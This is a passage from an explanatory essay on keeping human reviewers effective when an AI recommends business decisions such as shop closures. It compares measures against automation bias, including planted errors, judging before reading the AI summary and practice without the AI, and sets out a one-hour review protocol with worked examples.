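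Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that companies should combine small steps into one meaningful decision for reviewers. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm work partway through instead of only at the end. If an AI recommends closing a shop, a person should therefore review the plan before the company negotiates with the landlord.

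The pathology experts relied more on AI under time pressure, which supports limiting reviewers' caseloads. However, a time limit made little difference to Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers.

Airports already use **planted errors** in luggage screening. Software adds images of fictional weapons to scans at unpredictable moments, then immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends the method because people become less alert when real faults are rare. The method also gives reviewers the kind of immediate feedback that helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and it directly measures the share of planted errors they catch.

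A few tests give only a rough measure of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 56% to 94%. That range is enough to distinguish her from someone who catches three, but not from someone slightly better or worse. Twenty tests would double the work of a director who reviews 20 closures a year. With two tests a year, even a director who catches 80% of errors would miss at least one planted error in 36% of years. The company could instead test her on old files in one afternoon, but she would know it was a test.

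**Practice without the AI.** The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged and the pilots, who lacked training for that situation, failed to recover from a stall. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing failures during training reduces automation bias. In Kornowicz's experiment, people without AI mentioned about three facts when explaining their decisions, while those with AI mentioned two or fewer. If managers also consider fewer facts when an AI helps them, the director has another reason to work out a few closures without it each year.

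The table compares the measures by the problem they address. Some of these judgments rest on experiments and others on how the measure works.

| Measure | Missed errors | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat, if the reviewer has not seen the summary |
| Sources before the summary | Helps if the sources contain the missing fact | Helps |
| Explanations alone | Unreliable | No, and they can add to it |
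| Evidence without a recommendation | Mixed results | Helps in part, since the AI still selects the evidence |
| An opponent with separate sources | Probably helps | Probably helps |
| A second AI with the same data | Catches some reasoning mistakes | Little |
| Fewer cases and larger reviews | Probably helps | Little |
| Planted errors | Measures them and may keep reviewers alert | No, unless the tests also vary the wording |
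| Practice without the AI | Probably helps | Helps indirectly |
| A second signature on the same summary | Little | No |

### A one-hour review of a shop closure

The shop chain could combine the better-supported measures in a review that takes the director an hour per shop. An analyst who doesn't run the AI system would prepare the source file. A colleague from the property department would study the same sources, without the AI's summary, and prepare the best arguments on both sides.

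| Minutes | What the director does |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Reads the sales, rent, wages, lease and shop manager's comments, and looks up the planning register herself |
| 20–25 | Writes "close", "keep" or "renegotiate", with her main reason and what she expects to happen if the shop stays open |
| 25–40 | Opens the AI's recommendation and checks its main figures and assumptions against the sources |
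| 40–50 | Hears her colleague argue against the option she now favours |
| 50–60 | Approves or vetoes the closure, and records any change of mind and the fact that caused it |

If the system proposed closing 20 shops, the chain could add nine that the system would keep. The director would receive the full list of 29 at the start so she could see which shops are close together, but nobody would tell her which 20 the system had chosen. She would know that most of the 29 were proposed closures, so this would only partly hide the system's recommendations. Her reviews would take 29 hours, compared with 60 for 20 files at three hours each, but the analyst and the colleague would also need time.

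Suppose a reviewer finds planning permission for 300 homes beside a shop and writes "keep" before reading the AI's forecast that the shop will lose £80,000 a year. She then checks the forecast's assumptions, sees that it is based on the local population staying the same, and vetoes the closure. If she had read the forecast first, she might never have opened the planning register.

At another shop she writes "keep" because sales are rising. The AI recommends closure and mentions a clause in the lease that would make the chain pay £250,000 for a new roof if it stays. She had missed the clause, so she looks for it in the lease, finds it and approves the closure. The AI corrected her, and the record shows which fact changed her mind.

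At a third shop she switches from "keep" to "close" after reading the summary but can't name a new fact that persuaded her. She may have weighed the same facts better the second time, or the summary's wording may have swayed her. The chain could require her to set that file aside overnight and reread the sources before she decides.
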